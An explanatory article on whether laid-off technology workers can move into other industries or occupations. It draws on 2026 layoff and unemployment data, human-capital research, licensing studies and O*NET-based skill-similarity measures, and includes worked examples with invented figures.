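# Can displaced technology workers move to other sectors? Domain knowledge, retraining and the spread of AI

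## The argument and the workers it concerns

Technology workers who lose their jobs often hear that their skills will carry over to other fields, such as health care, banking, law, education or the skilled trades. This advice became common after late 2022, when Twitter, Meta, Amazon and other large technology companies laid off thousands of employees. It has persisted while AI systems have taken on more programming work. Critics answer that these fields require specialist knowledge that takes newcomers years to acquire, and that AI is changing them too. The dispute matters to the workers, who must decide whether to hold out for another computing job or spend time and savings on training, and to the governments that pay for much of that training.

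### Technology workers and the two kinds of move

A technology worker is a person in a computing occupation (developer, tester, analyst, administrator), whatever the employer's industry. In 2019 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, distinguished a job, which is what the individual does, from an industry, which is what the employer produces. Even in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most technology workers, only 58% of staff held technology occupations. In software publishing the figure was 40%, and the rest worked in sales, recruiting, bookkeeping or management.

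A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the employer eliminated it. The term excludes developers who resign or are fired for misconduct, and graduates who never found a first job.

A developer who has spent eight years on billing software loses her job when the company drops the product. If a hospital hires her to maintain the system that sends orders from the wards to the pharmacy, she has made a sector move, because she has changed industry but kept her occupation. She still writes code, reads error logs and queries databases. She has to learn what a medication order contains, which privacy rules cover it and whom to call when one goes missing, but the hospital pays her while she learns. If she becomes a nurse instead, she has made an occupation move. In the United States, she must first complete an approved nursing course, which usually takes one to four years depending on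 the degree she already holds, and then pass a licensing examination. Her years of programming count for almost nothing towards either. The two moves differ in how much domain knowledge she needs before she starts work. Domain knowledge is the facts, rules, judgement and contacts that a particular field's work requires, as distinct from general technical skill. The hospital's IT department can hire her with little of it, while nursing consists largely of it.

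Most technology workers in the US and Britain already work outside technology companies. CompTIA, which sells IT training and certifications, puts the share at 60% for the US in its annual *State of the Tech Workforce 2026* (2026) and at 56% for Britain in *The UK tech workforce in 2026* (2026). After the technology industry, the largest American employers of these workers are professional, scientific and technical services, then finance and insurance, then the public sector. Professional services include consultancies and engineering firms, so some of the 60% work in places similar to a software company.

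The share comes to between 3.5 and 4 million people, depending on the total used. CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring* reported more than 6.6 million technology workers in November 2025, while Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026) gave a CompTIA estimate of 5.9 million for May 2026. The difference of about 700,000 probably reflects a change in the list of occupations rather than lost jobs, since official figures for March 2026 still imply about 6.6 million people working in computer and mathematical occupations.

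### The job market in late 2026

Technology companies have announced more job cuts this year than any other industry. In its monthly *Challenger Report*, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 178,450 announced technology cuts in the United States from January through November (Blumenfeld, 2026). That is 16% more than in the same months of 2025, while the total for all industries fell by 41%. Technology accounted for 26% of all announced cuts. The pace has slowed, with technology firms announcing 6,949 cuts in November, 44% fewer than a year before.

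These are announced job cuts, sorted by the employer's industry, so they include recruiters at a software company but not developers laid off by an insurer. If the cuts fell evenly across staff, and if the shares that Indeed Hiring Lab found in 2019 still held, between 71,000 and 104,000 of the 178,450 jobs would have belonged to technology workers, or one to two percent of the occupation.

Unemployment among technology workers rose and then fell. In computer and mathematical occupations it was 3.9% in March 2026, up from 3.1% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the increase was among women, whose rate rose from 2.5% to 5.0%, though monthly figures for groups this small are volatile. By July the rate for technology occupations was down to 2.8%, according to CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026). In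 November US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall and national unemployment was 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), published the same day, reported that employers were still adding technology workers.

Kumar (2026), in *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015*, reported a gloomier figure of 2.74 million jobs in September, 120,000 fewer than a year earlier. That total is less than half the number of technology workers and probably refers to the government's "information" industry, which includes film, broadcasting and telecoms but omits most developers. Other countries may differ from the United States. *'Very disheartening'* (2026), in Information Age, the magazine of Australia's computing society, describes a shrinking technology workforce in that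 country.

The official figures also allow a comparison with the fields that displaced technology workers hear recommended.

| Occupation group (US) | Unemployment, March 2025 | Unemployment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Legal | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Education, training and library | 1.8% | 2.7% |
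| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Healthcare support | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Low unemployment among nurses and lawyers could reflect a shortage of staff, but it could equally reflect licensing that keeps outsiders from competing. The building trades, often suggested as an alternative, have more unemployment than computing.

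An occupation's unemployment rate is a poor guide to what happened to the people who left it. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job and stop counting them once they take other work. *In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers* (Nickelsburg, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes laid-off technology workers who had taken lower-paid temporary jobs or left the field, all of whom count as employed. The rate can also miss newcomers. *Sofija har sökt 700 jobb* (Kollega, 2026), from a Swedish union magazine, describes an assistant nurse who earned a programming qualification, searched for a job for half a year and returned to care work. Under the American rules, her months of searching would have counted as unemployment in healthcare support.

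### The pessimistic argument

The case against an easy move usually turns up in fragments. Reconstructed as a single argument, it has four claims:

1. AI reduces the demand for software work, so displaced technology workers cannot count on another computing job.
2. Technology workers expect their skills to carry over to other fields, and so misjudge what a move will cost them.
3. Other fields need domain knowledge that takes years to acquire.
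4. AI is automating those fields too, so the jobs may have shrunk by the time a newcomer is ready for them.

The claim about software demand starts from the abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled developer a day or more. Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for layoffs. They attributed 142,393 cuts to it from January through November, 21% of the total across all industries, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Challenger figures. These are employers' own explanations, however, and automation sounds better to investors than weak sales or past overhiring. The claim also depends on employers not ordering much more software as it becomes cheaper.

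The claim about expectations is different because it concerns what people believe. A move can be hard even for someone who judges it correctly, but overconfidence would explain why people turn down a lesser computing job, or enrol in the wrong course, and regret it.

Domain knowledge is central to the argument, and economists have a theory of why it loses value outside its field. This loss mainly affects workers who change occupations. A developer who moves to a hospital's IT department avoids most of it, but she still faces the fall in demand, since AI can write a hospital's code as easily as a software company's. A developer who leaves software to become a nurse faces the full knowledge barrier. The pessimist therefore has a different objection to each kind of move, and evidence against one does not refute the other.

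If AI is spreading to other sectors, long retraining becomes riskier, because a field may have changed by the time a three-year course ends. Employers outside technology have begun to cite AI when they cut jobs. Andy Challenger, an outplacement executive, remarked on the shift in November, naming consumer-products makers and insurers (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). But this claim is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lack of domain knowledge keeps outsiders out. If AI can supply what a specialist knows, an outsider using it might do the specialist's work after much less training. Both claims can hold only if AI replaces some of the experts' labour without making beginners competent. That could happen if the tools handle routine cases but an expert still has to catch their mistakes. Much of the disagreement is over whether this happens, which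 is an empirical question.

### The optimistic reply

The optimistic argument starts with demand from employers. *Casualties of Big Tech layoffs find other companies are clamoring to hire* (Lev-Ram, 2023) reports that when the layoffs started, organisations outside the technology industry were glad of the chance to recruit. Walmart had more than 20,000 engineers, data scientists and designers, and JPMorgan Chase had 55,000 technologists. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest health-care system in the United States, had over 700 technology vacancies. These employers had struggled to compete with technology companies for staff during the boom, and they now offered stability. Layoffs outside the technology industry had fallen in 2022.

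All of those jobs were sector moves, which require the least new knowledge. They did not always pay as well. The department's technology chief told Lev-Ram that an engineer in the Washington area could earn up to 66% more at a technology company. The article dates from January 2023, before AI agents could do much of a developer's work, so it is better evidence of how employers respond to a glut of developers than of what they want now.

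More recent hiring figures still support the optimists. According to CompTIA's annual report, nearly 275,000 active US job postings mentioned AI skills in January 2026. AZ Big Media's *Arizona will add 4000 plus new jobs to tech workforce in 2026* (2026) lists finance and insurance, manufacturing, retail and health care among the seven sectors that posted most of them. On this view, AI changes which technologists employers want, and a bank that adopts AI needs people who can make it work with the bank's own systems. CompTIA also projects about 323,000 openings a year through 2036 just to replace technology workers who retire or leave. However, a mention of AI in a job posting is weak evidence of demand for technologists, since many such postings ask only for familiarity with the tools. CompTIA's projection also assumes that employers will keep replacing the workers who leave.

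The other half of the reply concerns the workers. Many have degrees, and programming has always required them to learn new languages and tools every few years. CompTIA puts the median technology salary at $112,805, more than double the median for all US occupations. Someone who has earned that much for a decade may have enough savings to spend two years in a classroom, which a displaced factory worker seldom has. But technology workers also have more income to lose, because few new careers will match their salary at the entry level.

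Optimists also apply this case to changes of occupation, with less evidence. WorkLife's *From code to the cockpit* (2025) describes former technology staff who manage hospital record systems, repair heating systems or maintain aircraft. It notes that aviation mechanics can earn up to $120,000 and may need as little as 18 months to gain their certificates. That is much less than the years pessimists have in mind, and it shows that fields differ in how long they take to enter. But the article treats the hospital systems manager and the aircraft mechanic as examples of one trend, when only the mechanic has changed occupation. Its quotations come mostly from consultancies and vendors, and it has no figures on how many people make either move. It also reports that banks expect 31% more demand for technology roles and a 40% decline in face-to-face and record-keeping positions, which may reassure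 developers but not those who plan to retrain as bank clerks.

### The evidence for each claim

Counts of jobs, vacancies and layoffs can show that demand for software work fell, but they separate AI from other causes poorly. The job cuts of 2022, for example, followed a pandemic hiring spree and a rise in interest rates, and came before AI could have replaced many developers. To test whether technology workers' expectations are accurate, researchers need to survey those expectations and compare them with what later happened to people who changed sectors. Individual stories of disappointment are not enough, because reporters are less likely to cover people whose plans worked out.

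Several kinds of study bear on domain knowledge. Human-capital theory and measures of the distance between occupations predict which moves should be costly. Payroll and tax records from earlier technology layoffs, in years when AI played no part, show what the moves cost, and career data since 2022 provide more recent evidence. Evaluations of retraining programmes test whether a course can make moving easier. Figures on AI use and employment in health care, law, finance, teaching and the trades bear on the spread of AI to other fields. Experiments that give AI tools to people without specialist training directly address the conflict between the last two claims by measuring how much of an expert's work an outsider can do with the tools.

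## Why expertise in one field loses value in another

Economists treat skill as a form of capital because people spend time and money to acquire it and then earn more. Gary Becker, who did most to develop this theory of human capital, divided it in the early 1960s into general and specific. General human capital, such as literacy or knowledge of a common programming language, raises a worker's productivity as much in other firms as in the one where she learned it. Specific human capital raises her productivity only in the firm that trained her. For example, an administrator may know which of her employer's databases holds the correct customer addresses, but no other company will pay for that knowledge.

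Becker used the division between general and specific skills to predict who pays for training. An employer has little reason to pay for general skills, since the worker can take them to a competitor. The worker therefore pays, through fees or a low wage while she learns. With specific skills, either side can lose its investment, because the employer may cut the job or the worker may quit, so they tend to share the cost and the return. After some years, a worker with such skills earns more than any other firm would offer her. If the employer then eliminates her job, she loses that extra pay even if she is as capable as before.

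If a developer moves to a hospital's IT department or retrains as a nurse, her prospects depend on whether employers pay for experience in an industry, an occupation or a set of tasks, as well as experience at a particular firm. Labour economists have disagreed about this since the 1990s.

### Industry, occupation or task

Derek Neal argued in *Industry-Specific Human Capital* (1995) that workers build up skills specific to their industry. He used the Displaced Worker Surveys, in which the US government asks people who have lost a job about their old and new wages, to compared workers who found a new job in their old industry with similar workers who changed industry. Among those who changed, long experience and long service at the old firm went with much larger pay cuts. New employers in the same industry paid for that service about as much as firms usually pay for seniority among their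 own staff, which they would not have done if it had taught people only how their old firm worked.

Parent (2000), in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, reached a similar conclusion about workers in general. He used two surveys that follow the same Americans over time, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth for 1979 to 1996 and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) for 1981 to 1991. In the working-paper version, he tested Robert Topel's estimate that ten years with one employer raised pay by about 25%. When Parent accounted for each person's total years in the industry, the estimated gain from staying with one employer fell sharply. It almost vanished once he also corrected for the tendency of well-matched workers to stay longer. The result held for both broad and narrow definitions of industry, though in the working paper it varied by occupation.

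If Neal and Parent are right, a developer who leaves a software company for a hospital loses whatever extra pay her years in the software industry had earned her.

But people who stay in an industry usually stay in their occupation too, so a study that counts only years in the industry may attribute the value of occupational experience to the industry. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, counted both and found that five years in an occupation raise wages by 12% to 20%, other things being equal. Once they accounted for occupation, time in an industry or with an employer explained relatively little of wages. In a 2004 version, they put the gain from ten years in an occupation at 19% or more. They used newly released files from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), in which staff had reclassified people's old jobs. Reclassification matters because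 a clerk who codes the same job differently from one year to the next records a change of occupation that never happened, and such errors hide the value of staying in an occupation.

*Industry- and occupation-specific human capital* also found that occupations have more specific skill requirements than industries. It used linked records of employers and employees to study workers whose firms had closed, and corrected for the fact that people partly choose where they go next. Closures are useful to study because everyone loses their job, good workers included. Workers who changed both occupation and industry took a larger pay cut than those who changed only one. On this evidence, the developer would keep most of her earning power if she worked as a developer at the hospital, but would lose much of it if she became a nurse.

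Occupational titles are still a crude measure of how much a worker's skills have to change, because a developer who becomes a data analyst and one who becomes a plumber have both changed occupation. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson scored jobs on four basic skills, using the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and matched the scores to the Displaced Worker Surveys for 1984 to 2000. Wage losses were more closely associated with changes in the mix of skills than with changes of industry or occupation code. Workers who changed their mix of skills had typically moved to jobs that demanded much less skill.

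Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, took this approach furthest, using German data on the tasks that people in each occupation perform. They proposed that much human capital is specific to tasks, so workers who change occupation can still use the skills they built on tasks that the old and new jobs share. Workers tended to move to occupations with similar tasks, and the more experience they had, the more similar the new occupation was to the old one. Task-specific human capital accounted for up to 52% of wage growth. They concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought.

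The task account explains most of the earlier findings. Changing occupation is usually costly because the tasks change, but the cost can be small when they do not. "Occupation move" is therefore too broad a category to guide someone choosing a new career, and economists have reason to measure how much the tasks of particular occupations differ.

It also implies that a developer should lose little by changing sectors, since she does much the same work in the new industry. The experience of California engineers who lost aerospace jobs at the end of the Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. The state had a large electronics industry where they could have used many of their skills, but Thomas and Ong (2002) found in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* that they went through long spells of unemployment and earned less when they found work. This may be partly because so many engineers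 were looking for work at once, so the case does not prove that their knowledge was worthless outside aerospace.

All of these studies use wages as an indirect measure of skill. Some employers pay more than others for the same work, so a worker who loses a job at a higher-paying employer will earn less even if all her skills carry over. Most of the samples end by about 2000 and cover workers of every kind. Programmers may differ from the average because their tools go out of date quickly and nearly every industry employs them.

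### A worked example

An example with invented figures makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose the developer from the billing-software company has ten years' experience and earned $120,000. Her education and general work experience would earn her $80,000 in a field she knew nothing about. Her skill as a developer added another $30,000, and her knowledge of the billing-software industry added $10,000.

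| New job | General | Occupational | Industry | New pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at another billing-software firm | $80,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 | 0% |
| Developer at a hospital | $80,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $110,000 | −8% |
| Data analyst at a hospital | $80,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $95,000 | −21% |
| Customer-support manager at a billing-software firm | $80,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 | −25% |
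| Nurse | $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 | −33% |

In this example, the data analyst keeps half of the occupational part because half of her tasks stay the same. Under a simple count by occupation, she would keep none of it.

Which move pays more depends on the split between the occupational and industry parts. If the amounts were reversed, with $10,000 for the occupation and $30,000 for the industry, the hospital developer would earn $90,000 and the support manager $110,000. Kambourov and Manovskii's results resemble the split in the table, while Neal's and Parent's give more weight to industry.

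The table leaves out the cost of getting into the new job. If the developer could start at the hospital at once but spends two years on a nursing course instead, she gives up $220,000 in pay, has to cover the course fees, and then earns $30,000 a year less. She would recover some of that as she gained nursing experience. A real hospital would pay her the going rate for new nurses, which may be more or less than $80,000.

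The calculation assumes that demand for each skill stays the same. If AI made programming cheaper, the $30,000 would shrink even for developers who never moved, and those who retrained would give up less.

### What domain knowledge consists of

Economists infer domain knowledge from wages and seldom describe it. It has several parts, and people acquire them in different ways.

Facts and rules are the easiest part of a field to teach. A nurse learns the normal range for potassium in the blood, and an actuary learns how much money an insurer must hold in reserve. But many rules are not in any textbook. In TechChannel, a publication for people who work with IBM systems, a programmer describes taking over a billing program after its specialist had left. Most of the business rules were undocumented. If a customer paid late and owed only the late fee, the program had to add the fee to the next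 bill, because a late fee alone could not make an account overdue. A balance of less than a dollar did not count as overdue either. Both rules are easy to understand, but a newcomer has to find out that they exist, usually by asking someone. *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992) describes much of the knowledge on large software projects as "folklore" that only human experts hold.

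People develop judgement by working on many cases. After hundreds of patients recovering from surgery, a nurse can often tell which of two quiet ones needs a doctor immediately. She learned this by making decisions, seeing how they turned out and having experienced colleagues correct her. A clever student can read a textbook in half the usual time but can do little to speed up the arrival of cases, since an accountant, for example, sees each client's year-end only once a year.

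Experience in a field also helps people notice that an answer must be wrong before they know why. An experienced developer suspects a mistake when a database query that should return thousands of rows returns twelve. On a hospital ward, she might miss a dose ten times too high because she doesn't know what a normal dose is. Newcomers find it hard to judge how much of this ability they lack, because the errors they miss look correct to them, whether they or an AI system made them.

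Building contacts and trust requires repeated dealings with the same people. A solicitor's clients return because she handled their last case well, and a hospital's IT staff learn which pharmacist will explain what really happens on a night shift. Some of these relationships are tied to a place as well as a field, so an established expert can lose them by moving to another city.

A licence is legal permission to do the work. Applicants need knowledge to get one, but however much they already know, they may also need to pay a fee, reach a minimum age or complete a fixed number of hours.

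A sector move mainly calls for the new industry's facts, rules and contacts, while a move into nursing calls for every part.

Even developers who never leave software need some knowledge of the application domain, which is the activity their software serves, such as air defence or telephone switching. Projects can suffer without it. For *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988), Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects. They examined three problems that damaged productivity and quality: thinly spread knowledge of the application domain, changing and conflicting requirements, and breakdowns in communication. The systems were mostly military, and many took hundreds of people five years or more to build.

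Most of the staff could program but knew little about what the system was for. Designers needed to know how people would use it in practice, but customers seldom told them. On about a third of the projects, one person had remarkable control over the direction and outcome, and colleagues sometimes credited that person with saving the project. These exceptional designers stood out for their knowledge of the domain. One interviewee said somebody had spent "a hundred million dollars" to put that knowledge in his or her head.

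This study supports pessimists about displaced technology workers because good programmers without domain knowledge built worse systems, and the knowledge took years and large sums to acquire. It also supports optimists, because these employers had hired hundreds of people who lacked that knowledge and paid them while a few learned, which is how a sector move usually works. Curtis and colleagues relied on interviews and had no comparison group of projects with better-informed staff, so they could not say how much money or time projects lost because of the problem. A small team that maintains a hospital website needs far less domain knowledge than the designers of a weapons system.

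### How far a general education helps

Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, offer some support for the optimists' view that a good education makes a move easier. They used US survey data that rate nearly a thousand occupations on 120 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge, from 0 to 7. They classed 31 of these, including oral expression, as general because most jobs require them at a moderate level or above. They classed another 46 as specific, meaning that few occupations need them, whereas Becker's term refers to value in a single firm. Programming is one of the specific skills, and its median level across occupations is only 0.87.

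The researchers then looked for skills that depend on other skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 occupations require mathematics, 10 require programming, and 9 require both. Then 90% of the occupations that require programming also require mathematics, but only 15% of those that require mathematics also require programming. The researchers would interpret this imbalance as a sign that programming builds on mathematics. Some imbalance would arise just because programming is rarer, even if the two skills were unrelated, so the researchers filtered out pairs that looked unrelated.

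The researchers found that many specific skills depend on general ones in this way, and they call these specific skills nested. Occupations that require more nested skills pay more, but most of that advantage disappears among occupations that require similar levels of general skill. This is encouraging for displaced developers, because part of the pay they seemed to earn for programming may have been for reasoning, reading and communicating well, which they can use in other jobs.

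The later steps remain, though. An earlier version of the paper, *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2023), compared registered nurses with nurse practitioners, who have further training and can prescribe medicines. Becoming a nurse practitioner required stronger general skills and more knowledge of medicine, therapy, biology and chemistry. A developer may already reason and communicate as well as a nurse practitioner, but programming hasn't taught her medicine. She would be closer to actuarial work, where she could build directly on her mathematics.

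Some skills also depend much less on general ones. Repairing is the researchers' main example, and it suggests that a developer's education would give her less of a head start in a repair trade than in a profession. Such skills are still valuable, since occupations that require more of them pay better than others with similar general requirements.

The survey describes occupations and did not track people learning new ones. The team acknowledged in the earlier version that an apparent dependency could reflect the order in which employers promote people as well as the order in which people learn. The study therefore cannot show how quickly a developer would learn nursing, or whether she would learn it faster than someone with less education.

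### Training times and licences

Entry requirements set a minimum time for changing occupations. The table gives typical American requirements for someone with a degree in another subject. Details vary by state.

| Occupation | Main requirements | Typical time | Pay while training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | Approved course with clinical placements, national examination, state licence | 12 to 18 months on an accelerated course, often after several months of science prerequisites | Usually none |
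| Electrician | Apprenticeship with classroom teaching; a licence in most states | 4 to 5 years | Apprentice wages from the start |
| Public schoolteacher | Teacher-preparation programme, supervised teaching, usually tests, state licence | 1 to 2 years | None on most traditional courses; a salary on many alternative routes |
| Actuary | A series of professional examinations | Often under a year to pass the first one or two; about 4 to 7 years to associate level | A salary once an employer hires the trainee |

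Longer training does not necessarily cost the trainee more. An electrician's apprenticeship takes more than twice as long as an accelerated nursing degree, but the apprentice earns a wage throughout. Insurers commonly hire trainee actuaries who have passed one or two examinations, and senior colleagues check their work while they study for the rest. A developer with a mortgage might manage either route more easily than a year and a half without pay, unless savings or a public training programme replaced the lost income. In all four occupations, trainees spend much of their time in supervised practice, where they see cases that a classroom cannot supply.

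Licensing seems to keep some people out of occupations they would otherwise enter. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, matched state rules to survey data on American workers from 2015 to 2022. Licensing lowered a worker's probability of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, which implies a fall from about 9% to 7%. It had no significant effect on leaving. The reduction came mainly from fees and minimum age and education requirements. Paying a fee doesn't add to an applicant's knowledge, so at least part of the barrier is separate from the knowledge the work requires.

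*Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity* (Kleiner and Xu, 2025) also found that licensing discourages entry, more so for people who already had a job than for those coming from outside employment. People without a job may have more time to complete the requirements, so displaced workers may face a somewhat lower barrier than developers who switch while still employed. Licensed workers also saw faster wage growth, so those who get in may recover part of the cost of getting licensed.

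The size of the effect is uncertain. Kleiner and Xu reported in their 2020 version that licensed workers were 24% less likely to switch occupations, but a set of their undated slides gives 13%. Both figures are for people leaving licensed work, and the Boston paper found no significant effect on leaving. The evidence on entering licensed work is more relevant to technology workers, because developers in the United States don't need a licence and so wouldn't give one up by switching.

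A new licence can also make it harder to move to another state. In *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, Johnson and Kleiner (2020) studied 22 licensed occupations, comparing those that have state-specific licensing examinations with those that have a national one. They found that licensing reduced moves between states, although the effect explained only a small part of the long decline in American migration. Nurses take a national examination, while the tests and courses required of teachers differ from state to state. A developer who retrains as a teacher may have to meet further requirements if she later moves to another state, which she would not have had to do as a programmer.

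## Measuring how far apart occupations are

To judge how much of a developer's skill another occupation would use, researchers need to describe both jobs on the same scale. For American occupations, they often use O*NET, the Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network, which has about 900 profiles covering more than 55,000 jobs. The profiles include ratings for 33 areas of knowledge, 35 skills, 52 abilities and 41 work activities.

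The O*NET questionnaires define knowledge as the facts and principles that a job requires, and a skill as the ability to do a task well, which people usually develop through training or experience. An ability is a lasting talent, such as a good memory, and a work activity is a set of similar actions that many jobs share. Workers and outside experts rate an occupation's knowledge and activities, while analysts rate its skills and abilities. Raters score each item's importance from 1 to 5 and its level from 0 to 7.

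The profiles describe occupations, regardless of industry. A developer at a hospital and a developer at a software company share one profile, so the measured distance between their jobs is zero. Skill distance is therefore useful only for studying moves between occupations. It does not measure how much a developer would have to learn about medication orders if she moved from the software company to the hospital's IT department.

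### From ratings to a distance

Researchers treat an occupation's skill ratings as the coordinates of a point and draw an arrow to it from zero. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two occupations' arrows. Because the ratings are never negative, it ranges from 0, for occupations with no skills in common, to 1, for occupations that use the same skills in the same proportions. Skill distance is 1 minus the similarity.

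The table uses invented scores out of ten for a developer, an insurance data analyst and a nurse.

| Occupation | Programming | Analysis | Patient care | Insurance knowledge | Similarity to developer, first three scores | Similarity to developer, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insurance data analyst | 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Nurse | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

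Multiplying each of the developer's first three scores by the analyst's matching score and adding the results gives (9 × 6) + (8 × 8) + (1 × 1) = 119. The lengths of the two arrows are √(9² + 8² + 1²) = 12.08 and √(6² + 8² + 1²) = 10.05. Dividing 119 by the product of the lengths gives 0.98. The same steps give 0.46 for the developer and the nurse.

On those three scores, the analyst's job looks almost identical to the developer's. Adding a score for insurance knowledge lowers the similarity to 0.82, because the analyst depends on that knowledge and the developer has hardly any. The nurse's similarity to the developer barely changes, because neither knows much about insurance. Leaving out domain knowledge makes jobs look closer than they are. In this example, the error is largest for the job that applies a developer's technical skills in an unfamiliar field, and optimists recommend many jobs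 of that kind.

Even with its knowledge ratings, the database would miss much of this difference. Its 33 areas cover the whole economy, so they include economics and accounting but not insurance. They also leave out the undocumented rules and personal contacts that a newcomer has to pick up on the job.

Cosine similarities from real ratings are also much harder to interpret than the invented ones. *Updates to Related Occupations for the O\*NET Program* (Harris and Dahlke, 2025), a technical memorandum for the database, reports that the average similarity between two occupations' knowledge ratings was 0.924, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The average is probably this high partly because importance ratings start at 1 instead of 0, so any two occupations appear to share a little of everything. If a careers website used these figures to tell a developer she was a "92% match" for an occupation,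 that occupation would be only about as similar to hers as the average pair are to each other.

Harris and Dahlke deal with this by measuring how far each pair of occupations lies from the average. Their relatedness score gives equal weight to the text of the two occupations' tasks, their knowledge ratings and their job titles. Suppose a pair's tasks are two standard deviations more alike than average, its job titles are as alike as average, and its knowledge ratings are one standard deviation less alike. The mean of the three is a third of a standard deviation above average, so the gap in knowledge offsets much of the similarity in tasks. Staff then check each occupation's ten closest matches by hand. In the 2025 update they replaced at least one match for 149 of the 635 occupations they reviewed, but only 3% of all the matches.

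The similarity score is an average with no minimum requirements, so a gap in essential knowledge, such as knowing a safe dose, counts the same as any other gap of equal size. The score also excludes licences. A similarity of 0.46 between developers and nurses therefore does not mean that a developer could do 46% of a nurse's job, or any of it.

### The adaptive capacity index

Two researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, used the ratings to estimate which American workers could cope best if they lost their jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the workforce. Their adaptive capacity index has four components:

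- the median worker's liquid wealth, which excludes homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt
- skill transferability, or how similar the occupation is to others
- the density of employment in the places where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

Manning and Aguirre expressed each of the four components in standard deviations from the mean, averaged them and converted the result into a percentile. The average worker in an occupation at the 75th percentile has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers.

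For skill transferability, they calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of occupations from the importance of skills and work activities. They then took a weighted average across all possible destinations:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Here Tᵢ is the transferability of occupation i, sᵢⱼ is its similarity to occupation j, Eⱼ is the number of people who work in j, and gⱼ is the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for j from 2024 to 2034. Suppose a developer could become only an insurance data analyst or a nurse, with the similarities of 0.98 and 0.46 from the example. If there are 1 million analysts and the bureau projects 20% growth, their weight is 1.2. If there are 3 million nurses and it projects 10% growth, their weight is 3.3. The developer's transferability is then (1.2 × 0.98 + 3.3 × 0.46) ÷ 4.5, or 0.60.

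The score is an average over every destination, including those a displaced developer would never consider. In this example nursing has nearly three times the weight of data analysis, although she would probably apply for the analyst jobs. Someone with one very good alternative can therefore get a lower score than someone whose skills are moderately useful everywhere.

Most computing occupations scored very high on the full index. Network architects and computer systems managers were at the 99th percentile, and web developers, software testers and information security analysts were at the 97th. Computer programmers, a separate category from software developers in American statistics, ranked only in the middle of occupations with high AI exposure, despite their savings. Manning and Aguirre attributed such middling scores to specialised skills or an older workforce.

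Across the economy, of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce with the highest AI exposure, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, had high exposure and adaptive capacity in the bottom quarter. The correlation between AI exposure and adaptive capacity was 0.50. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) replaced a commercial source with public data and found a correlation of 0.47 across 388 occupations. The similar result supports the calculation, but it doesn't test whether people in occupations with high adaptive capacity scores recover better after losing their jobs.

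### How much of the result comes from skills

The 97th percentile is a developer's position on the whole index, which includes savings and location, so it doesn't measure how well her skills would transfer. AI exposure is more strongly correlated with liquid wealth (0.59) than with transferability (0.23).

The published correlations allow a rough check of how much each component matters. The average of all four components has a correlation of about 0.50 with AI exposure, as in the paper. Leaving out transferability keeps the correlation at about 0.50, while leaving out wealth lowers it to about 0.30. The finding that highly exposed workers tend to be well placed to adapt therefore depends heavily on their wealth and hardly at all on how transferable their skills are.

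Savings help people get through a long search or retraining, but they are less certain to lead to a better job. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage. Research on longer unemployment benefits is mixed, with a small wage gain in Austria and a loss in Germany.

The main version of the index also omits the database's knowledge ratings. Manning and Aguirre tried other sets of ratings in an appendix and found much the same overall pattern. This is only weak evidence that the choice of skill ratings doesn't matter, because the pattern would hold even without the skill component. Adding knowledge ratings could still change the estimated transferability of particular occupations, including those of technology workers.

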